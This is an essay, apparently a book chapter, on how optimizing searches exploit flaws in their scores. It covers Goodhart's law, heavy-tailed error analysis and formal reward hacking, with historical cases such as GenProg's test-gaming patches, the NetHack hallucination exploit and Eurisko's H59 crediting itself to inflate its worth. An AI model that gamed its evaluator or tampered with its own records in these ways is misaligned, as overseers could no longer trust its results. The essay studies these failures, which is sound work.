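Eric Holloway, an engineer, argues more broadly that no machine can keep producing new inventions forever. Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* (2018) is his plain-language version of a proof from a paper he wrote with Marks. In it, an inventor offers a king a machine that will produce new inventions forever. The king's adviser supposes that the shortest recipe for the machine has 100 lines. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 inventions, each with some ingredient that nobody could derive from the others. Then no recipe for the whole collection could be shorter than 1,000 lines. But the 100-line recipe already produces the collection, which is a contradiction.

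The adviser is using a very demanding sense of "new". A program of a few lines can print prime numbers forever, and each one is new in the ordinary sense, even though it follows from the program. The adviser also forgets the random numbers. If an evolutionary run uses a million coin flips, instructions for reproducing its exact results may have to list many of those flips, which would make them much longer than the search program.

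In their technical paper, *Observation of Unbounded Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms is Unknowable*, Holloway and Marks argue for a narrower claim, that no algorithm can detect unlimited novelty. Even if they are right, a program might produce novelty forever without any algorithm being able to confirm it. Holloway's summary for general readers, that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate", is much closer to Lovelace's view than to his own theorem.

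Other papers draw more hopeful conclusions from the same branch of mathematics. *To a mathematical theory of evolution and biological creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) proves that randomly mutating software will evolve in two idealized models, and works out how fast. The models rely on an oracle that answers questions no program can answer, so nobody could run them as they stand. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) argues that an evolving system's behavior is novel and unpredictable because no program can compute which states are well adapted.

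A search can defeat its designer's intention with a single program that need not be especially original, so the question of escape hardly depends on who is right about endless novelty. Holloway makes a more relevant point about genetic programming in Mind Matters' *Can AI Really Evolve into Superintelligence All by Itself?* (2020), where he complains that its solutions "tend to optimize for quick hacks instead of fundamental insights". He blames Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

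Defenders of the dependence view hold that the designer supplied the answer, so it is awkward for them that the search so often returns programs the designer would call hacks. This happens because a score picks out every program that does well on it, including hacks.

### Which target?

Suppose Dembski and Marks are right that the designer supplied all the information that guided the search. We still have to choose a target to calculate active information, and Felsenstein and English point out that the target can be any set of candidates. It could be the programs that score well or the programs the designer wanted.

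In the example of the two tests for x² + x, these sets are different. The building blocks allow 22 trees with up to three leaves. Five have zero error on the two tests, but only two of those compute x² + x. The other three compute 2x or 2x². A search that tries the smallest trees first and stops at the first perfect score always returns x + x.

| Target | Chance for one blind guess, p | Chance for the search, q | Active information |
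| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero error on both tests | 5/22 | 1 | about +2.1 bits |
| x² + x for every x | 2/22 | 0 | minus infinity |

The search is perfect when judged by the score, but it matches the designer's intention less often than picking a tree at random, which would be right one time in eleven. The designer supplied the same information in both cases.

Dembski and Marks's theory allows for this result. They insist that information helps only if it is accurate, and imagine someone who is told that all the digits of a lock's combination are odd when they are even. That person would do better to guess at random. A fitness function can mislead a search in the same way, even though the designer supplied all of it.

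## Why a strong search finds the errors in a score

In the x² + x example, the search went wrong after looking at only the smallest programs, but people who worry about exploits argue that a stronger search often makes the problem worse. Selection acts on the score, so it favors a high-scoring program equally whether the program is good or the score overrates it. A search that examines more candidates finds both better programs and more badly overrated ones.

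Samuel could have accepted every step of this argument, because it does not rely on a hidden will or a coding mistake. The harm done by overrated programs depends on how large the errors in a score can get and how common the large ones are.

### Half merit, half error

Suppose that each candidate's score S is the sum of its true value V, meaning how well it serves the designer's intention, and an error E, meaning how much the score overrates it:

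S = V + E.

Suppose also that V and E are independent and that both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores then follow a wider bell curve, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

On average, the highest of 10 random draws from the standard normal distribution is about 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 is about 3.24. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score, about 2.2 for the best of 10 candidates and 4.6 for the best of 1,000.

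V and E have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so on average each makes up half of it. The highest scorer of 10 therefore has a V of about 1.1 on average, and the highest scorer of 1,000 has a V of about 2.3.

The longer search helped, since the winning program is twice as good as the top scorer of 10, although a designer who expects its value to be 4.6 will be disappointed. The errors reduce the gain, because selecting directly on value would give 3.2 from the same 1,000 candidates. A noisier score reduces it further. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winning score is value, and the top scorer of 1,000 has a value of about 1.4.

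### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar effect in 1975 while discussing monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. To win, a player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. This almost never happens by chance, so researchers usually train AI players on the game's points instead. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring players stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

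David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into four variants in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize these variants. Most of the examples here are new.

- Regressional: the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so top scorers are partly lucky, as in the calculation above. A basketball coach who picks players by height alone runs into the same problem.
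- Extremal: the score tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among ordinary programs a faster one may well be better, but the fastest program of all does nothing.
- Causal: the score and the goal go together, but raising the score does not bring about the goal. Good programs may tend to have more comments, but adding comments to a bad program doesn't fix it.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims games the measure, as when a company tunes a product to a published benchmark.

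Regressional errors are the easiest to deal with. In the calculation above, the designer only has to halve the score to get a fair estimate of the value. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because they may not show up until the search is strong enough.

Evolution can also produce programs that look as if an adversary wrote them, although nothing in the run has aims. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the evaluator, regardless of what the agents intend, and links the pressure on that gap to how aggressively a system searches.

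### When huge errors are not rare enough

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. City sizes, for example, are heavy-tailed, and a few cities are hundreds of times larger than a typical town.

Suppose half of all candidate programs are good (value 1) and half are worthless (value 0). Each program's score is its value plus a random error independent of that value, and the designer keeps only the top scorers. The table shows what percentage of the kept programs are good under three error distributions: normal with standard deviation 1, exponential (an error exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ), and power law (an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1).

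| Programs kept | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Best half | 69% | 73% | 88% |
| Best 10% | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| Best 1% | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| Best 0.01% | 99% | 73% | 53% |

To reach the same score as a good program, a worthless one needs an error that is larger by 1. With normal errors, the larger error becomes relatively less likely as the cutoff rises, so good programs make up more and more of those selected. With exponential errors, the larger error is always less likely by the same factor of e, or about 2.7, so raising the cutoff eventually stops increasing the share of good programs. With power-law errors, an error of 22 is almost as likely as an error of 21, so at high cutoffs a good program is hardly more likely to be selected than a worthless one. Yet the power-law score looks best under mild selection,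 so a designer who tested it by keeping the top half of programs would probably be very pleased with it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved similar results for values spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the survivors levels off if the errors are exponential. If the errors follow a power law, the average rises and then drops back to its level without selection. They suggest that when a score has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive, and that even at a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%.

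They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user. The measured score underestimated how much the user would get hooked on earlier recommendations, but its correlation with the true score was still 0.8. They drew 100,000 settings at random. The setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best setting had a true score of 56,539.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general result for errors that are independent of value. If the errors have a heavy tail and value has a sufficiently lighter one, the survivors' average value returns to the population average as the bar rises. If the errors have a thinner tail than any exponential curve and value has no upper limit, the survivors' average value grows without limit.

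A heavy tail can also help the designer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that selection remains useful if a few programs are so much better than the rest that value has a heavier tail than the score's error. A gentler search can help too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a class of tails lighter than a power law, picking the best of n candidates raises the score only about as fast as a power of log n, which avoids the most severe failures.

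The assumption that value and error are independent is doubtful, because a program that games the score can often skip the work that would have made it valuable. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. If value and error both follow bell curves and value varies more, harder selection still increases value, even when the two are correlated. But in their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly in programs with little value, and selection pushes value down to its minimum.

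Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers written by a language model, and searched for strings with extreme scores. Most scores followed a rough bell curve, and the search found only small rewards. This suggests the errors in those models have light tails. But a sample of 30,000 has only about a 3% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in a million.

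### One exploit in ten thousand

Suppose the errors are normal again, except that one candidate in 10,000 contains an exploit. The exploit is worth nothing but outscores every honest program. The chance that at least one of n candidates contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of an exploit | Value of the top-scoring honest program | Average value of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
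| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 3.1 | 0.0 |

A designer who tests the score on 1,000 candidates has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the designer then buys a hundred times as much computing power, the search will almost certainly return the exploit. Programs that do the task as intended also improve with the larger search, but the exploit scores higher.

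Checking a score on typical programs doesn't do much to stop a strong search from finding its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a system with three possible outputs, which have probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The score ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks informative. But the rare output is the worst of the three and has the highest score, so optimizing for the score shifts the system toward it.

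The calculation treats candidates as independent draws, but in an evolutionary run they descend from one another. Once a program with an exploit appears, it wins its tournaments and its descendants can soon fill the population. If part of an exploit earns some extra points, selection can build the rest step by step. But an exploit that needs several parts, none useful alone, may never appear.

A program trained to play NetHack found an exploit that weaker methods had missed. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down, and it earned a reward when the software detected the Oracle next to it. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on this task without demonstrations from human players. *Motif* (2023) describes a method that adds a second reward. A language model judges which of two game messages is more promising, and a reward model learns from those choices.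 The program learned through reinforcement learning, not evolution, but reinforcement learning also searches for behavior that scores well.

The original paper reports a success rate of about 30%, and Dharna and colleagues give 40%. But the player almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, then killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures. The player then stayed close to a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the Oracle. The software checked only appearances, so it recorded a success.

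A player trained on the task's own reward did not find this exploit. The researchers speculated that the language model's guidance had made the search powerful enough to reach rarer parts of the game. Better guidance raises the chance that each candidate contains the exploit. If that chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a run of only 1,000 candidates will almost certainly find it.

Still, the stronger method did not always cheat. When the researchers reworded the language model's instructions with almost no change in meaning, the player learned to go down and look for the real Oracle. The method also did well, though it succeeded less often, on a version of the task that did not count hallucinated successes.

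### Scores that never reverse a ranking

Perhaps a designer could find a score that is simpler than the real goal but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They compare a true reward with the proxy that the designer uses in its place, over some set of policies, which are rules for how to act. If J is the total reward that a policy can expect, the two rewards are hackable when there are policies π and π′ with

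J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The rewards are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another would improve the score while making the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is really worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one room it omits can never outweigh the rooms it counts. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot would clean the attic instead of the other two rooms, which are worth more together.

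Even the good proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one time in ten, and otherwise does nothing, has a higher proxy reward than one that always cleans the kitchen (0.1 versus 0), but a lower true reward (0.1 versus 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If policies can vary slightly in every direction, and the proxy's weights differ from the true reward's by more than scale, some small change will raise one total and lower the other.

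The result is less discouraging for a finite set of policies, such as all programs up to a certain size that make no random choices. Some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out. But designers can't learn from the proof whether their own proxy is one of these. The score from the two tests for x² + x, for instance, is hackable, because it ranks 2x above x² even though x² is closer to the right answer for every input above 2.

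An unhackable score isn't necessarily good, either. The definition allows ties, so a score that gives every program the same mark is unhackable but useless. In other ways, Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". For example, it counts a dishwashing robot's proxy as hackable if the robot could do more good by solving climate change, even though the robot is unlikely to learn how to do that while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which hacking happens only if optimizing the proxy gives a worse result than some baseline, such as typical human driving.

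Designers often score programs in a simulator, which can mislead a search even if the reward is perfect. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same kind of definition to simulators, based on whether one policy could do better than another in simulation but worse in reality. This is essentially unavoidable over large sets of policies, and the guarantee for finite sets no longer holds. However, the paper derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a system can plan before the simulator's errors might reverse a ranking by more than a chosen amount.

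### What the score leaves out

A score can also go wrong by omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the machine must trade some attributes for others. The objective gives no reward for preserving the omitted attributes, and the paper proves that if the machine settles on a final state, every one of them will be at its minimum.

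Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100.

Suppose no amount can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the objective can still go up, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is now 14.1, less than at the start.

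Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can be as large as you like. This requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that some omitted attribute can fall very low. The theorem assumes that the objective stays fixed while the machine keeps optimizing. It does not apply if the machine can leave the omitted attributes alone, or if people step in soon enough.

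Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to very capable systems with fixed objectives that judge only outcomes. Under conditions they specify, optimizing such an objective leads to catastrophe unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. (This information specifies the target, whereas Dembski and Marks's active information measures help in hitting it.) Under the same conditions, incompetence is harmless. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over, and rearranging the whole world to suit the wrong objective takes great skill. Limiting the system's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

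This result depends on the assumption that most ways of rearranging the world would be far worse than leaving it alone. That seems reasonable for a machine with great power over the world, but it hardly applies to a search for polynomials, where the worst outcome is a wrong formula. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that we should expect some reward hacking under any finite evaluation. It offers more practical advice, which is to check more of the qualities where failure would be most dangerous instead of trying to eliminate hacking altogether.

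### When the evaluator checks exactly what the designer wants

These problems do not arise if the evaluator checks exactly what the designer wants. The error is then zero for every program, so a harder search can only help.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares an exact check with an approximate one. In its experiment, a system generates N candidate answers and keeps the one that a verifier rates highest. When the verifier executes the candidates to check them, the true score rises steadily with N, up to 0.83. When the verifier has learned to estimate correctness, the true score peaks at around N = 512 and falls to 0.10 by N = 2,048, even though the verifier's ratings keep rising.

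The paper's claim that nobody can game reality, only predict it, is too strong. People still have to choose what to measure, and evolved circuits have exploited the physical conditions of their tests.

Formal proof is a better example of an exact check. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof against fixed rules. If the statement is the one the designer wanted to prove, any proof that passes is acceptable, however strange it looks. Even a search through a billion attempts should not find a false proof that passes, unless the checker has a bug. Dharna and colleagues warn that an optimizer could learn to exploit a proof checker, as it could a simulator or a laboratory, but a small, well-tested checker has few flaws to exploit.

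A proof still has to prove what the designer needs. A computer-checked proof that 2x passes the tests at 0 and 1 would be valid, but it would not help a designer who wanted x² + x. The designer might also want more than a correct result. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a checker that looks only at final answers can reward a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. That matters a lot to someone who wants to learn from the reasoning, though hardly at all to someone who just needs the number.

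For x² + x, three tests and a limit on the polynomial's degree are enough to make the evaluator exact. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact test of whether a program drives considerately or recommends videos that people will be glad they watched.

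## What evolved programs and circuits did

Before language models could write programs, researchers who evolved them rarely had an exact evaluator, and they traded stories about the results. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 of these stories from the people involved. The scoring method usually stayed fixed throughout a run, and researchers often discovered its flaws only by looking at the winners.

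### Tall walkers and empty lists

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks for brains. He hoped they would walk or slither, and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over. Falling moves a tall creature's middle by about half its height, so taller creatures scored better without walking. Some also somersaulted to get further. Sims stopped this by giving each creature time to collapse before he started measuring.

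Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. At first, each creature's score was the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the search returned a tall tower that scored well by standing still, because its center of gravity was already high. Krcah then scored creatures by how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better, but when Krcah watched them, each turned out to be a long pole with a heavy head on top. It kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot up into the air.

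GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for buggy software, scores each candidate repair by how many tests the repaired program passes. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out, but people write tests for human programmers, who already know that sorting must keep the numbers. Another project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, using almost no processor time.

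Many perfect scores suddenly appeared several generations into the run, which led researchers to catch the program that deleted its answer files. They inspected the high-scoring programs by hand and found that they were still broken.

If a simulator produces the score, errors in its physics can be worth more than good engineering. Sims's simulator calculated motion in small steps, and its errors built up when something moved fast. When he tried to evolve swimmers, some creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water on energy that came from nowhere. Lehman and colleagues have many more cases like this, including these:

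| Task | What earned a high score | What evolved | How people noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn which objects are food and which are poison | Eating the food and leaving the poison | Networks that ignored the objects and simply alternated, because the experiment always presented food and poison in turn | The networks had almost no connections |
| Work out underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions | Waves that lined up by a standard geological criterion | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert looked at them |
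| Find a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physics model | Every atom at the same point | The physicists objected that this was impossible |
| Brake an aircraft landing on a ship | Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | A braking force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero | Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once |

The physicists patched their carbon model, but the next run produced a solution that violated a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues point out that experts don't think to rule out such solutions in advance because they seem too ridiculous.

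### Opponents, chips and radio waves

The surroundings that an evolved program exploits can include other programs. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's AI class at the University of Texas at Austin held a five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe tournament on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. Networks that opened with a very distant move won many games because the opposing programs expanded their model of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

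The most famous case of a search using its physical surroundings took place on a real chip. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) set out to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it, configured by 1,800 bits. The circuit had no clock or outside components to help with timing, and each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones it had to time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

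To score a circuit, Thompson played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and added up its output voltage over each burst. The score was

F = (1/10) |k₁ × (total for the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (total for the 10 kHz bursts)|.

A circuit therefore scored higher the more its output differed between the two tones. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to each tone, so with the constants k₁ and k₂ both set to 1, a circuit that merely passed its input through earned a small score, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants until these circuits scored zero.

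The search kept a population of 50 and ran for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. The final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Only 32 of its 100 cells affected what it did. Some of those had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value. He suggested that they influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers intend the transistors in such cells to act as on/off switches, but the search had used whatever they physically did.

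The circuit was less fragile than later accounts suggest. Lehman and colleagues, for instance, write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions and exploited quirks of one particular chip. Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10 °C range that the population had experienced during the run, and outside that range its output was unsteady for a small part of the time. When he moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

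The circuit was strange, but it did what Thompson intended. He wanted a circuit that told the tones apart, and he had deliberately dropped the usual rules of digital design to see what was possible with the chip's physics. The score didn't measure how well the circuit would work on other chips, so the design might not have suited a manufacturer who wanted a million copies. Thompson saw this problem and planned to test each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures.

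Jon Bird and Paul Layzell found circuits that did miss the purpose. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, which is a circuit that generates a steady rhythm of its own. The target was 25 kHz, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate, and in early experiments that rewarded only oscillation the search never got going. Layzell therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was just noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

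fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when f is on target. Below 60 Hz, only the strength counted. Layzell chose this limit because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz, and he did not want to mistake the hum for an oscillator.

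In an experiment to evolve oscillator circuits, ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some other high-scoring circuits gave only a weak, rapidly changing signal when the researchers examined them with an oscilloscope. These circuits had apparently been amplifying radio waves from nearby PCs, which the experimenter had not allowed for. The waves were steady enough for two milliseconds to earn a good score, and the metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial.

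Other circuits depended on the laboratory in ways nobody had planned. In earlier experiments, some used the oscilloscope as a path to ground and stopped working when someone unplugged it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell never fully explained even the successful circuits, and replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%.

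### Taking the credit

The records a search keeps about its candidates can also be manipulated. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s, used heuristics (rules of thumb) to invent and test new concepts, and it could also invent new heuristics. It gave each item a "worth" between 0 and 1,000 to record how useful it had been.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, soon had a worth of 999. In *Nature of Heuristics III*, Lenat (1983) recalls examining it excitedly but not seeing what made it so good. By monitoring it, he found that whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers.

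This was difficult to prevent because Eurisko's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually made a small part of the program impossible for the rest to modify. Unlike Sims's falling walkers, which did not alter his measurements, H59 altered the records that determined its own worth, making it an early case of interference with the evaluator.

Lenat also used Eurisko to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of a space-war game with about 200 pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them small, slow and heavily armored. The design also exploited oddities in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. The fleet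 won, and the organizers changed the rules for the following year.

Lenat called these discoveries loopholes, not insights into naval warfare. They defeated the intentions of the people who wrote the rules but helped Lenat win the tournament, as he had wanted, so whether something counts as an exploit can depend on whose intentions we have in mind. Lenat also stayed closely involved, checking the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time and weeding out heuristics he disliked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%.

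Ordinary genetic programming has a milder problem of this kind, even when programs cannot touch any records. Over the generations, programs tend to fill up with junk code that does nothing, until running them all becomes very slow. This happens even though the score does not reward length. Crossover and mutation usually do harm, but if nine-tenths of a program is junk, a random change will probably land somewhere harmless. A program with more junk is therefore more likely to have children that score as well as it does. Selection favors whatever helps a program's descendants keep their scores, as well as whatever earned the score.

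### Surprises worth keeping

Some results that looked like exploits turned out to be valid solutions. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on a multiplexer, a device that forwards whichever of its inputs it is told to. The system returned solutions that seemed to have too few rules to do the job. The experimenters suspected a fault in the score, so they tried one of the solutions on every possible case, and it got them all right. The rules ran in a fixed order, and the evolved solution used that order to do some of what would normally have required extra rules.

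Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive toward a light. They wondered whether evolution would produce the textbook design, which steers smoothly toward the brighter side. Many of the robots instead reached the light by spinning. Spinning worked at high motor speeds where the textbook design failed, though it looked inefficient. It also coped better with differences between robots, and the robots got stuck in corners less often.

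The best-known useful surprise came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where engineers evolved an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites that flew in 2006. The search scored simulated antennas on how well they would send and receive in the directions the mission needed. The winner looked like a bent paper clip. Engineers built it and measured its performance before launch. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn of the same NASA group notes that several evolutionary algorithms had produced designs that inventors had already patented.

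Strangeness was therefore a poor guide to a result's quality. Hodjat's tiny rule set and the aircraft brake that relied on an overflow both looked too good to be true, and the experimenters could tell which was valid only by checking something other than the original score.

### Thirty-two stories and no denominator

These stories show that exploits happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because nobody counted the uneventful runs. Lehman and colleagues asked for contributions on mailing lists, received 90, and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They write that the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for, but this is an impression, and they leave a proper survey to future work.

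The collection could also make exploits look rarer than they are, because researchers usually fix the problem, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Exploits that nobody notices also go unreported.

GenProg provides something much closer to a proper count. In 2012 its developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, obtained the patches, which are the changes that GenProg had made to the code, and checked them again. GenProg had often produced several patches for the same defect, so there are two ways to count:

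| | Defects | Patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported as repaired | 55 | 414 |
| At least one patch really passes the tests, or the patch itself does | 18 | 110 |
| At least one patch is correct, or the patch itself is | 2 | 5 |

(Qi and colleagues also judged that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did, so there had been no bug to repair.)

Most of the patches failed the first check because the original testing software had accepted wrong results. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code 0, which normally means "no error", without checking the image. For PHP, a programming language, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP and ran on the version that GenProg had just altered. A bad patch could therefore break that script too, and the testing software counted some of the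 resulting crashes as passes.

The other problem was that the tests covered too little. Of the 110 patches that really passed, 104 amounted to a single deletion or a single command that made the program skip some of its code. Usually only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature got rid of the failure. One set of these patches removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

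Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It produced test-passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, so it did slightly better than GenProg without using evolution. This makes GenProg a poor example of a powerful search getting around its designers' intentions. Bad patches that passed the tests were much easier to find than good ones, just as 2x was easier to find than x² + x.

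Better tests stopped GenProg from producing bad patches but did not lead it to good ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg in the cases where it had gone wrong. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. They suggest that the correct repairs may have been outside the set of changes GenProg could make. The score also gave the search little guidance, because most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, and a patch could improve their score only by passing that last test.

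This conflicts with the more favorable account by Lehman and colleagues, who write that GenProg is "often successful" and that changing the score or forbidding certain behavior eventually led to improved programs. Two of their co-authors, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, helped create GenProg. The two papers describe different experiments, so both accounts could be accurate, but only Qi and colleagues give counts.

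Other counts are similar, though less extreme. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, and a third system, Nopol, on Java bugs. According to the summary in *ARJA* (2017), the three systems found patches that passed the tests for 47 of 224 bugs, and manual checks confirmed correct repairs for nine. The experiment stopped at the first patch that passed, so it may have missed later, correct patches. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020), only 2 of 52 patches that removed code were correct. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) found that even in larger sets of possible changes, correct patches were rare, and incorrect patches that passed the tests were more common.

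The GenProg results show that a field can mistake exploits for successes for several years. It would be wrong to conclude from them that 99% of evolved programs are exploits, because program repair is only one use of evolutionary search and its tests were often very weak. Researchers have since become more careful. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), for example, reports test-passing and correct patches separately, and two of its authors inspected every test-passing patch by hand.

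### What kind of bug?

Greg Fish's "only a bug" reply fits some of these cases well. The aircraft simulator mishandled large numbers, and the PHP tests ran on the wrong version of PHP. But these mistakes were in the evaluators, so reading the evolved programs' code would not have revealed them.

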